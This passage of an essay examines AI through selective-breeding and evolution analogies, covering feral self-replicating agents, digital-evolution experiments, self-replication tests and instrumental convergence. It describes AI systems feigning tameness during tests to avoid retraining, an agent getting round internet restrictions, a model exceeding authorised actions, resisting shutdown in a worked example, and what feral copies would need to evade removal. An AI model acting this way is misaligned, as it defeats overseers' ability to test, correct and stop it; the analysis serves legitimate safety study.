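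Breeders can also select for both traits. Border collies are among the cleverest and most obedient dogs because shepherds wanted both traits. But selecting for two traits slows progress because fewer animals qualify. One animal in ten is in the top tenth for a single trait, but only one in a hundred is in the top tenth for two unrelated traits, and fewer still if the traits conflict. Müller and colleagues mention such a trade-off between usefulness and controllability in their reply to the commentary. A developer can accept slower progress in exchange for more obedient systems, provided competition from rivals allows enough time.

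### Resistance to control

Partial control can make a population harder to control. Insecticides have bred resistant insects just as antibiotics have bred resistant bacteria, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect the same of AI systems that copy themselves. Imperfect control over their reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help them escape it.

Suppose a monitoring program deletes 99% of ordinary self-copying agents in each sweep but only 90% of a rare variety that is harder to detect, so an agent of the rare variety is ten times as likely to survive. If the survivors restore the population to its original size between sweeps, and the rare variety starts out as one agent in 1,000, it will make up about half the population after three sweeps. The program would then delete a smaller share of the agents in each sweep, although nobody had changed it.

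This requires a population of agents that multiply without permission, which a developer does not face when rejecting a faulty model before release. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore put the most emphasis on preventing such a population from forming. They want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under central human control that is, in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, "absolute and complete". People would have to approve any step a system takes to deploy or host itself. Developers would also have to record and review the small files of altered weights that people use to modify models, much as a breeder keeps a pedigree.

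In 2021, *Robot Evolution* similarly suggested letting robots reproduce only in a central facility, which could limit how many it made each day, test the offspring and halt the whole process with a kill switch. Central control is practical for robots because building them takes metal and motors, but a model is a file, and once a developer has published its weights, nobody can be sure of finding every copy. Central control could still cover the large data centres that the biggest models need, but not the smaller models that people have already downloaded.

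Boudry and his critics are close to agreement here. He and Friederich accept that AI systems would pose a grave danger if they multiplied without supervision and competed for computing time and money. They illustrate what such selection could do with a scenario by Pedro Domingos, in which an army walls off a jungle and leaves millions of robots to fight for control of a factory. The winners use the factory to copy themselves, and over time the robots become smarter and deadlier. Boudry thinks that an accident or a malicious person will probably release self-replicating AI at some point, and that it would be hard to eradicate, like the enchanted broom that becomes two when the sorcerer's apprentice chops it with an axe.

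Boudry does not expect a catastrophe, though. Antivirus companies have kept up with computer viruses for decades, and he thinks obedient AI systems would help people hunt down feral ones. He also notes that predators rarely kill off all their prey, but admits in a footnote that people are a large exception, having driven many large mammals to extinction during the last ice age. Those mammals faced a far more intelligent opponent and had no comparably intelligent ally. His optimism therefore depends on domesticated AI remaining loyal and at least roughly as capable as the feral kind.

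### Many breeders

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also object that Boudry and Friederich picture one breeder in charge, although anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. In a passage Boudry quotes, they write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company might select for docility, but a platform that adopts its model could then select for whatever keeps users online, and criminals could select for skill at breaking into computers.

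Boudry answers that selection by many people is still selective breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers made separate choices about their crops and dogs, without a central plan. He argues that the varied tastes of the people selecting AI systems make it less likely that the systems will all develop in one direction, just as dogs did not all become fighting dogs. When a platform selects for addictive software, the harm comes from people who want money, as it does when a tobacco company designs a more addictive cigarette.

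The cigarette comparison is useful because it suggests a remedy. Governments can tax, sue or regulate a tobacco company, but not a mosquito. Selection by platforms may involve less choice than Boudry suggests, though. Suppose a platform tries out a hundred versions of a chatbot and automatically keeps whichever one holds users' attention longest. Its managers chose the measure, so this is breeding. But if the winning version works by making lonely users feel guilty about leaving, the managers have selected a trait they did not want and perhaps would have forbidden, and they may never find out.

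Although variety among breeders makes a uniform population of selfish machines less likely, having many breeders raises the chance that some machines will escape and become feral. If 1,000 developers each have a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of a self-copying system, and their accidents are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses control in a given year is 63%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry present as a step towards open-ended evolution, raises the same question of who is selecting. It keeps an archive of programming agents, has a language model rewrite one of them, and tests whether the new version works. The agents improve at programming, and so at producing better agents. Boudry points out that people chose the two sets of programming problems on which the agents' success depends. If the test is who controls reproduction, he is right,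 and these agents are as domesticated as the harnesses at Salesforce. They would no longer be domesticated if their skill let them decide for themselves how many copies to run.

### What tests can miss

In their reply, Müller and colleagues defend the claim that breeding can go wrong even when people control it completely. As AI systems become more complex, they write, nobody will understand what goes on inside them, so people will have to judge them "phenotypically", by their visible behaviour. Tests of behaviour can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures.

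Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 10,000 uses. A developer who tries it 1,000 times has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers use it a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure, and those tests would have to resemble what customers do.

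Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that people may have to select on surface features, but replies that breeders always did so until recently, and produced docile dogs without knowing anything about genes. He and Friederich had already noted that this kind of selection carries risks, such as producing poisonous potatoes. In the 1960s, American breeders selecting for frying quality developed the Lenape potato, which made excellent crisps but also contained unusually high levels of a natural poison. They had to withdraw it from sale in 1970. The example supports Müller on the risk of selecting blindly, but it also shows that people can recover from such a mistake when the damage appears slowly and they can stop planting the crop.

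An AI system might also behave well because it is being tested. Boudry and Friederich consider this close to circular as an explanation of selfishness, since a system can hide selfishness only if it is already selfish.

But a system could have a reason to feign tameness without being selfish. Suppose training had left a system with the aim of protecting forests whatever the consequences, and the system understood that developers would retrain it if they discovered this aim. It could protect the forests by behaving as the developers wished until the tests were over. This system isn't selfish in Boudry and Friederich's sense, since its own survival is not among its unconditional goals. Natural selection is only one possible source of such an aim.

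Feigned tameness can also evolve without any intent to deceive, just as cuckoo eggs came to resemble the host's. People have bred such mimicry by accident. Asian rice farmers have pulled up a weed called barnyard grass by hand for many centuries, missing the plants that looked most like rice. One variety now resembles young rice so closely that the two are hard to tell apart before they flower.

Boudry accepts that blind evolution can produce deception of this sort, but doubts that it explains deception by current language models. In his view, they produce deceptive text mainly because they learned from human writing and continue whatever story they are placed in. In his later essay he adds that a model in use has nothing to gain from deception, because deceiving people doesn't affect whether it spreads.

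That last claim is too strong. A single conversation usually doesn't change a model's weights, but a developer who releases the version with the best test results will copy whatever helped it pass. If one version passes by being honest and another by giving false answers that testers believe, both can spread. The weed shows how slight the initial difference can be. But the weed multiplies outside farmers' control and they have to find it one plant at a time, whereas developers who discover a trick can change the test and withdraw every copy they host. How much hidden misbehaviour accumulates depends on how often developers discover it.

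### Precaution and thresholds

The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment. Under that principle, scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. Müller and colleagues go further, arguing that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to act according to the worst of them.

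Boudry replies that this ignores the harm precaution can do. He blames excessive fear of nuclear energy for tens of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution, because countries burned fossil fuels instead. But he takes seriously a narrower principle, defended by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for catastrophic and irreversible risks.

His criticism applies to the demand that people act on the worst case, since almost any large decision could conceivably lead to disaster whichever way it goes. It applies less well to the declaration, which is limited to cost-effective measures and so leaves room to weigh their drawbacks. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which Boudry supports, would burden few people, because few have a legitimate use for software they cannot recall. A general slowdown of AI research could delay new medicines, among other things, and would need a stronger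 justification.

They also argued over an analogy with COVID-19. The April paper asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus descended from others that had evolved in wild animals over a very long time, whereas AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues answered that their point was that people knew the routes by which new animal diseases reach humans and could have regulated them better. Boudry doubts that anyone could have listed all those routes in advance, and expects feral AI to be just as hard to predict. If so, regulators would do better to restrict unauthorised copying in general than to list dangerous designs.

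To enforce any such rule, an inspector would have to know when a system had become capable of evolving. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose five things to look for:

- whether the system can replicate or start new instances by itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools, code or altered weights persist in later versions
- whether something produces variation, such as fine-tuning or self-modification
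- whether rewards, test scores, sales or survival select among the variants
- whether the system can reach the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers

They want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records. They would also allow a system's release only if it meets fixed conditions, including being unable to acquire computing power or deploy itself without supervision and passing a shutdown test specified beforehand.

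The list makes the dispute easier to settle in particular cases, but some of its items matter more than others. The Salesforce harnesses have persistence, variation and selection, and they use tools while solving their tasks. They remain domesticated because the company's procedure determines which of them are copied. An inspector who counted features would rate them as highly evolvable, but would pass them if independent copying were the only test. Rana and Singh propose thresholds without saying how much of each feature should trigger which controls.

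### Whether competition leaves breeders free to choose

The fox researchers could take forty years because they had no competitors. Hendrycks thinks AI developers lack that freedom, because they must use whatever works best to keep up with their rivals. He sees an early sign of this in the shift from programs with readable rules to neural networks, which work better but which nobody fully understands.

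Boudry and Friederich answer with the history of other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because of better engineering, regulation and passengers' fear of crashes. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Safety standards for nuclear power also rose for decades, although early critics expected competition to erode them, and nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces.

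In both industries a failure is hard to hide and hurts the company responsible. Competition works less well when the harm falls on other people. Oil companies began selling leaded petrol in the 1920s, and drivers liked it because it made engines run smoothly. The lead poisoned everyone's air, and no driver could avoid that by switching brands. It was removed only through regulation, which began in earnest in the 1970s. An AI agent that quietly breaks rules for its owner's benefit is more like leaded petrol than an unsafe airliner.

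Boudry and Friederich discuss two other ways AI differs from aircraft and reactors. It has a far wider range of uses, so regulators cannot concentrate on a few known failures such as a loss of coolant. It is also opaque even to its makers. They concede that both differences make AI harder to regulate, but deny that either would favour selfishness in particular. A system with many uses has to satisfy many people, each of whom will reject it for different faults.

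Even companies that would all prefer to be careful can end up being careless. Imagine two companies that have each found a fault in a new model. Each can release the model now or spend three months on the fault, and its profit depends on what the other does:

| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | $5 billion | $1 billion |
| Company releases now | $8 billion | $3 billion |

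Whatever the rival does, a company earns more by releasing now. If both release now, they earn $3 billion each instead of the $5 billion each they could have earned by waiting. But if an early release also carries a 10% chance of an accident for which the company must pay more than $30 billion, waiting becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Liability law can therefore restore the breeder's freedom. However, a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit has little extra effect once the possible damage exceeds the company's assets.

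A 2026 policy change at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides some evidence of how AI companies behave under this pressure. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. Hendrycks would expect this, since a company that waits alone has the worst outcome in the table.

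On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. He proposed putting outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The other two steps require rivals to act together. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

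OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what people had authorised it to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters, 2026). Earlier that month, OpenAI had also said it would pause other training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

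Here OpenAI acted like a breeder rejecting an unruly animal, despite strong competition, which counts against the view that companies will release whatever works best. It is limited evidence, because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell and so lost less by waiting than a company with nothing else to offer would have. The tests also revealed the fault, and a company cannot withdraw a model over a fault it has not noticed. The delay also doesn't show what OpenAI will do if a rival takes its customers in the meantime. Together, the events suggest that companies can still reject a particular model but find it much harder to slow down for long unless others do too.

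Boudry is more hopeful about competition. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that the pressure to release new models has also led companies to build better alignment tools, and that models have been scoring higher on alignment tests. Businesses do have reason to want agents that follow instructions. But the tests measure visible behaviour, so higher scores alone cannot show whether a model has become more obedient or just better at passing the tests.

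### Who the breeder is

The comparison with dogs assumes that people do the breeding. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February.

Claude did this work under human supervision, and leading a piece of research is different from deciding which model to release. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led what, so errors in their judgement could have affected the figure. It also covers only one company, so we can infer little from it about the rest of the industry. The rapid increase is still worth attention because a breeder's work consists largely of research.

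A breeder has to produce variants, judge them, and decide which ones to multiply. Dairy farmers have already handed much of the judging to computers, and many choose bulls from a computed ranking of genetic merit. People are still breeding the cows, because they decided what the ranking should measure and can change it if the cows become lame. An AI company could likewise let its models propose designs and run the tests while people set the standards and make the final choice.

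Human control over selection becomes less secure if people can no longer tell whether a model is ranking its possible successors correctly. The model may share their faults, since it comes from the same lineage and learned from much of the same text, so it could miss those faults when evaluating them. People would still approve each release, but the model's rankings would largely determine which designs survived.

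Boudry and Friederich argue that selection among AI systems that directed their own improvement would not be blind, because the systems would use foresight. They wonder why a superintelligent system would submit to anything as clumsy as natural selection. This may be correct, but it offers people little protection. A herd that arranged its own matings with foresight would still be feral, because its owners would have lost control of its reproduction. Foresight also doesn't remove selection between rivals. Companies plan carefully, and some still go bankrupt while others grow.

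It would help to know how often human supervisors overrule the AI systems they check. A very high approval rate could mean that the systems' work is good or that the supervisors have stopped paying attention. Airports face a similar problem with staff who watch luggage scanners for hours and almost never see a weapon, so they occasionally insert images of weapons into the scans and record how many the staff catch. An AI company could do the same by adding deliberately flawed models to the candidates for release.

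## What happens when software evolves or copies itself

Belyaev's foxes took decades to breed, but computer programs can go through more than a thousand generations overnight. Researchers have therefore used programs to observe evolution since about 1990. In some experiments they choose which programs reproduce by testing them, as a breeder would, and in others they set no test.

### Parasites in Tierra

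In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, one of the first software worlds in which no breeder chose which programs reproduced. It held short programs that only copied themselves. Ray wrote the first one, which was 80 instructions long, and put it in a block of memory with room for 60,000. The program found the markers at its beginning and end to work out its length, reserved a free stretch of memory, and copied itself there one instruction at a time. It then repeated the process, as did the copy.

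Tierra gave each program a little processor time in turn. Once the programs filled about 80% of the memory, a routine that Ray called the reaper began deleting them, starting mostly with the oldest and those that made the most errors. Tierra also introduced random mutations, including about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied. The programs therefore varied, passed on their variations, and competed for memory and processor time without any goal set by Ray, which made Tierra a small version of the ecosystem scenario.

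Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions. One kind arose from a single mutation that made a marker in the middle of a program look like the one at the end. The program then measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only that much, leaving out the code for copying. Its offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs run each other's code, so they could reproduce if a full-length program was close enough.

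The parasite had less code to copy, which gave it an advantage when Tierra favoured small programs. As parasites crowded out their hosts, many parasites no longer had a host's copying code nearby and died. The hosts then recovered, and the cycle began again.

Some programs of 79 instructions resisted this parasite, until a 51-instruction parasite appeared that could exploit them. Other programs, called hyper-parasites, captured the processor time of any parasite that ran their copying code, and the parasite copied the hyper-parasite from then on. They drove the ordinary parasites extinct. Some of the hyper-parasites' descendants could reproduce only beside similar programs, with neighbours passing control back and forth. Then cheats of 27 instructions appeared, which sat between these neighbours and captured control as it passed.

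None of these programs had goals, yet selection favoured some that multiplied at the expense of others. Tierra therefore supports Hendrycks's premise about selfish behaviour where programs multiply freely. But cooperation also evolved in Tierra, and there were no customers who could refuse to copy a parasite.

Ray confined his programs to a simulated computer partly because he feared that programs evolving on real computers might be hard to eradicate. He also doubted that they would evolve much there, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code stops it working. He gave Tierra a simpler language, with 32 instructions, in which programs located code by matching patterns instead of using exact addresses. This made mutated programs more likely to run.

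Tierra also supplied free memory, free processor time and a steady stream of mutations. The internet supplies none of these. Its computers normally copy files without errors, and their owners want the memory and processor time for other purposes. Even with Tierra's advantages, researchers who later measured the complexity of its programs found no lasting growth.

### Passing the test without doing the job

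Most engineers who evolve software do set a goal and must measure progress towards it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose programs evolved in unexpected ways. In many of these stories, the programs scored well without doing what the researcher wanted.

A system called GenProg evolved repairs for a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked whether the numbers the program returned were in order. One repair made the program return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. Other tests compared programs' output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, and a flaw in the tests then gave it and all its competitors perfect scores. In another experiment, Karl Sims wanted simulated creatures that could walk, but when he scored their average speed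 over ten seconds, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over.

Another case is closer to a test for tameness. Charles Ofria helped create Avida, a later world of self-copying programs, and for one experiment he wanted to stop its organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. Whenever an organism mutated, the system measured how fast it reproduced in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Reproduction rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria had always used the same inputs in the test, and some organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received them.

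Ofria switched to random inputs like those in the main environment, but reproduction rates still rose. Some organisms now did the tasks that sped up their reproduction only part of the time. An organism that did them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, it could reproduce faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by monitoring the organisms in the main environment and removing any that would have reproduced faster than their ancestors.

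Ofria's organisms evolved to behave differently when tested, without any intention to deceive. This supports Müller and colleagues' warning about judging systems by their visible behaviour. It also suggests a remedy, since monitoring the organisms in their normal environment worked after two versions of the separate test had failed.

Misleading signals can evolve in the same way. In an experiment by Sara Mitri and colleagues, small robots earned rewards for finding food and avoiding poison, and they could switch on a blue light. After some robots evolved to treat blue light as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to switch on their lights beside the poison.

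Helpful behaviour can also survive when selection is against it. In a system called Aevol, digital organisms evolved to release a substance that benefited their neighbours. When researchers made producing the substance more harmful to an organism's own reproduction, most populations soon stopped, but some kept producing it in repeated trials. In those populations, the genes for the substance often overlapped with essential genes, so a mutation in one was likely to damage the other. AI systems might likewise keep a helpful behaviour for longer if losing it also meant losing a skill that customers pay for. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee such a link in a large neural network.

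Lehman and colleagues chose the most surprising stories from 90 submissions, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often such things happen. In the GenProg cases, researchers eventually got working repairs by improving the tests or forbidding certain behaviour. But they had noticed that something was wrong and could run the experiment again. People may not get a second try once evolving software has spread beyond their control.

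### Language models that reproduce

Avida's organisms are much simpler than a language model. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) investigates whether language models could also reproduce and evolve. Copying a model's weights file produces an exact duplicate, so it introduces no variation.

Hintze instead used a genome, a text of about 1,800 characters. The system both follows this text as instructions and copies it, as a cell does with DNA. A computer runs the text as a program, which builds a small language model and trains it to recite the text. The recited version then becomes the genome of the next model. The model chooses each character partly by chance, so it sometimes makes mistakes, and these are the mutations.

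The first models had about 1.2 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and took 20 offspring from each. In each generation, about 14 of the 20 were exact copies. The rest had mistakes that stopped them from reproducing, which fits Ray's point about brittle code. Hintze then added passages to the genome that the computer would copy but not run. A mistake in one of these turned "ever" into "evs.", and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

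To find out whether selection could improve copying, Hintze started again with a model that made exact copies only 5.5% of the time. A population of 100 such models competed, each with the same amount of computation. Each model used part of it for its own training and the rest for producing offspring, so models that took less computation to train and copied accurately tended to leave more working descendants. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. The improvement came from two mutations, one that made the model slightly larger and one that made it learn faster.

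In an earlier run, Hintze had chosen the parents by how quickly they replicated, without checking whether their offspring worked. In the 17th generation, a mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 places for parents. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

Hintze also gave some genomes extra material to carry. One carried a short story, which lost its title and shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 characters over 300 steps. Another carried 100 facts that its model could recall when asked, and after 300 steps the model got only 84 right. Selection did not act on the story or the facts, but it did act on a third genome's instructions for a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. These instructions improved from roughly chance performance to a perfect score in 107 steps. They improved so fast largely because the genome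 included code that varied them while leaving most of the rest of the genome unchanged.

In Hintze's models, whatever was not selected for gradually decayed. The docility that people had bred into AI could decay in the same way if feral systems copied themselves imperfectly and gained nothing from being docile, though systems that copied themselves exactly would keep it. A reader of Boudry's essay suggested that feral AI would keep much of its docility, pointing out that feral dogs are still more likely to lick people than bite them. But many feral dogs live on people's scraps, so friendliness may still help them.

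Hintze compared several ways for a model to reproduce:

| Way of reproducing | Source of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the file of weights | None | Exact copies, so no evolution |
| Recite a genome and train a new model | Mistakes in the recital | Selection improved copying |
| Copy the weights with random changes | The changes | Populations died out, stalled or stopped mutating |
| Teach a new model with text from its parent | Mistakes in the text | The genome survived, but much knowledge was lost |
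| Copy the weights, then fine-tune them on inherited text | Changes to the text | Not tested |

For the fourth method, Hintze used a real language model with 600 million weights, one of the smallest available. Teaching its offspring with about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) took two days on a powerful rented chip. The offspring could recite the genome almost perfectly, but on standard tests it beat random guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. Hintze estimates that giving each of 100 offspring five times as much teaching would take about four and a half years on a single consumer graphics card.

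In all these experiments, an environment that Hintze calls "the box" ran the genomes and supplied the computing power. It also prevented the models from using the internet or reading each other's files. Hintze compares the box to the cell that a virus needs to reproduce, which is a fair answer to the objection that the models were not really reproducing. But a model outside the box would have to find its own computer, and nobody would be obliged to keep it running.

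### Why perfect copying would end evolution

Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection tends to favour more accurate copying. Unlike living things, software can copy itself without errors. Lehman and colleagues report an experiment in which digital organisms could evolve their own mutation rate. The rate fell to zero, which helped in the short run but stopped the organisms from adapting later.

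Evolution also stopped in twelve of Hintze's populations of models that copied their weights with random changes. A small error disabled the line of code that made the changes. Models with this error had no defective offspring, so they took over. Hintze then ran 80 more populations in which exact copies could not reproduce. All 80 died out, either because harmful mutations built up or because too few offspring differed from their parents.

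Hintze concludes that evolution among self-copying models may limit itself. The paper is a journal submission, and several of its results come from a single lineage, so they need confirmation. The conclusion also applies only to variation the models produce themselves. If two developers released different models that copied themselves exactly, one could still replace the other, although no new kinds would appear. People could also keep modifying the models.

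Copying an agent's weights exactly is weaker protection than it first appears, because an agent can change while its weights stay the same, as the Salesforce agents did when their harnesses evolved. If an agent wrote notes about what had worked and passed them to its copies, the copies would inherit something new even though their weights were identical. Hintze's untested fifth method is similar, because a model would pass on what it had learned along with its weights.

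### Whether today's models can copy themselves

Real models will not have an environment that does most of the copying for them, so the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, looks at the separate skills a model would need to copy itself. Its RepliBench tests, published in 2025, cover obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, running them on another computer and continuing to run there. AISI concluded that the models it tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, although they could do many of the component tasks.

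AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models succeeded at over 60% of simplified self-replication tasks in 2025, up from under 5% in 2023. The report draws on two years of government-led testing, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The tests covered components of self-replication, and AISI cautions that models would be unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

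Suppose a model must complete four independent stages to copy itself, and has a 60% chance of completing each. It would complete all four only 13% of the time, but if it could try 20 times without anyone noticing, it would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. A low success rate therefore gives less protection if people don't detect failed attempts. These tests measure what models can do when someone sets them the task, not how often they would try without being asked.

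Hintze reports a newer result on one narrow skill, writing a genome that works in the box. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven mid-sized models with public weights. Hintze also ran 18 models locally, each with at most 30 billion weights, and none succeeded. The smallest successful model had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as the one that Hintze reproduced by teaching. At present, the models that can write such a genome are far too large to reproduce by teaching, but any of them could be copied as a file.

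### Viruses and worms

Self-copying software has been escaping onto real computers for decades. In a reply to readers, Boudry calls viruses and worms a "natural experiment" in what happens when it does. He writes that they have had billions of machines to attack and have not come close to taking over the internet.

The record supports him. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm that infected several thousand computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet. Administrators around the United States studied it, shared fixes and brought it under control within days. The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, infected millions of computers. Security companies and internet authorities formed a group to fight it, and the internet kept working.

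But these outbreaks are better evidence about copying than about evolution, because most new versions of a virus come from programmers. When defenders blocked the internet addresses from which the Conficker worm received its instructions, its programmers released a version that could use many more. Ray thought that viruses could replicate but, fortunately, not evolve, which is closer to the truth than Boudry's claim that they have been "constantly mutating".

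Some computer viruses change their appearance each time they copy themselves. Usually a fixed routine generates a new disguise for every copy, so if one copy survives because its disguise happens to evade a scanner, its offspring do not inherit the advantage. Such a virus lacks the heredity that Lewontin's conditions require.

Malware, or harmful software, does evolve if we count its programmers as part of the process. They reuse code that has worked and abandon code that scanners detect, which is a kind of breeding by people who want to rob or spy on others. An AI agent that could rewrite its own software might take over this work from the programmers and continue it on every computer it reached. We can't judge from the history of computer viruses how well defenders would cope with that.

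Boudry himself describes a permanent arms race between attackers and defenders that neither side wins. The defenders are part of the reason there has been no catastrophe. When researchers find a new worm, they can study a copy and send a fix to millions of machines within days. Most criminals also do not want to bring down the internet, since they use it to make money. So defence has worked so far against programs that cannot think and whose writers usually wanted the internet to survive.

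In one respect, AI should be easier to contain than a worm. A worm can be small enough to pass unnoticed, but a capable model's weights take up many gigabytes and need expensive chips to run at a useful speed. The reader who raised the question with Boudry noted that every processor has an owner, and doubted that feral AI could steal enough computing power to improve itself unnoticed. Hintze also expects the covert spread of a current large model to be easy to detect, but warns that better hardware and algorithms could change this.

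Even so, defenders rarely remove every copy. Conficker was still running on hundreds of thousands of machines years after its peak, mostly old ones that nobody had updated. Self-copying software can last a long time on neglected machines without evolving or threatening anyone's control of the internet.

### What a lasting feral population would need

For feral AI to last, each copy would have to produce at least one successor, on average, before someone removed it. A population that did this and kept adapting would need four things:

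- **Computing power.** The 27-billion-weight model that wrote a working genome takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it would fit on the kind of chip that Hintze rented. A larger model would need several such chips for each copy.
- **Income or theft.** Hintze puts the rent for that chip at $100 to $200 for two days. A copy would therefore have to earn $350 to $700 a week merely to keep running, through accounts that banks and cloud companies can close. Theft would avoid the rent. OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026 that they could break into another company's systems, but keeping a stolen machine for weeks without its owner noticing is harder.
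- **Heritable variation.** Copies would have to differ in ways that affected their spread, and their successors would have to inherit those differences. The differences could be in the weights, or in notes and software that copies passed on.
- **Survival of removal efforts.** Copies would have to last long enough to reproduce. Identical copies would share the same weaknesses, so a method that removed one could remove them all.

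Variation among copies would matter most once defenders began removing them. Suppose a copy takes ten weeks on average to gather enough resources for a successor, and defenders find it after eight. Each copy then leaves about 0.8 successors, and a population of 1,000 shrinks to about 107 after ten generations. But if a variant lasts 12 weeks and its successors inherit whatever makes it harder to find, each copy leaves about 1.2 successors. The variant's numbers would grow about sixfold over ten generations while the rest of the population was dying out.

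Intelligent agents might also adapt without selection, if each could work out why others had disappeared. Defenders would then face opponents that changed tactics within one generation, which no computer virus has done without help from its author. The defenders would still not have to find every copy at once. If they cut the variant's average survival from 12 weeks to nine, for example by checking more often for unexplained use of chips, each copy would leave an average of only 0.9 successors and the variant would decline as well.

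## How machines could acquire rival goals without natural selection

Software that multiplied out of control might come to behave as though it wanted to survive, because the copies that kept running would make the most new copies. The models that AI companies sell did not develop this way. But premise 4 requires only that machines compete for what people need, and a machine might do so because of a goal it acquired another way.

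### The missing survival instinct

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people worry too much about machines developing rival goals. They described intelligence as the ability to gain knowledge and skills and apply them to a goal, and said it does not supply the goal itself. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct along with their intelligence. AI never went through natural selection, so its intelligence can serve any goal we give it.

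They support this by comparing male and female Asian elephants. The females are highly intelligent and live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. The males often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate. The wish to dominate therefore seems to depend more on how an animal reproduces than on how clever it is. The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). Raza (2015), in *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence*, went further and doubted that anything less than full Darwinian evolution could give a machine purposes of its own.

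In his summary of his paper with Friederich, Boudry points out that cattle, sheep and pigs still kick and struggle when distressed, even after thousands of years of breeding for docility. AI has no wild ancestors, so developers have no evolved instinct of this kind to remove.

Elephants are good evidence that intelligence by itself doesn't produce a wish to dominate. But AI will serve our goals only if we manage to give it those goals. Zador and LeCun cite Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being, but many of Asimov's stories are about robots that follow such laws with results nobody wanted. A machine without a survival instinct might still have a reason to stay in operation.

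### Goals that help with other goals

A chess program that has learned only by playing to win protects its queen because the queen helps it win. It has no instinct to do so, and it will give the queen up at once if that leads to checkmate. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that almost any system that pursues a goal efficiently would similarly protect its own operation as a means to that goal. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) lists four instrumental goals in his argument: becoming more efficient, keeping the main goal unchanged, gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.

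The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this idea instrumental convergence. He combined it with the claim that a system of any intelligence could have almost any final goal, so even a machine with a mundane goal might try to survive. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes a shorter version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead".

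In *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the idea to competition. They argue that a superhuman AI with no survival instinct would still want to survive, because it probably couldn't achieve its goals otherwise. They also argue that it would want to stop people from building a second superhuman AI, since it might have to share resources with a rival.

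For a goal to lead a system to resist shutdown, the system must choose actions by their likely effect on the goal, understand that a shutdown would get in the way, and have some means of preventing one. Resistance must also be more likely than compliance to achieve the goal. Suppose an agent designing a bridge has a 90% chance of finishing the design if it keeps running, while the agent that would replace it has an 85% chance. If the first agent resists, it stays on half the time, and otherwise the developer cancels the project. The design then has a 45% chance of being finished if the agent resists and an 85% chance if it complies, so an agent whose only goal was to finish the design would comply. If resistance worked 99% of the time, the chance from resisting would rise to about 89%, so the agent would resist.

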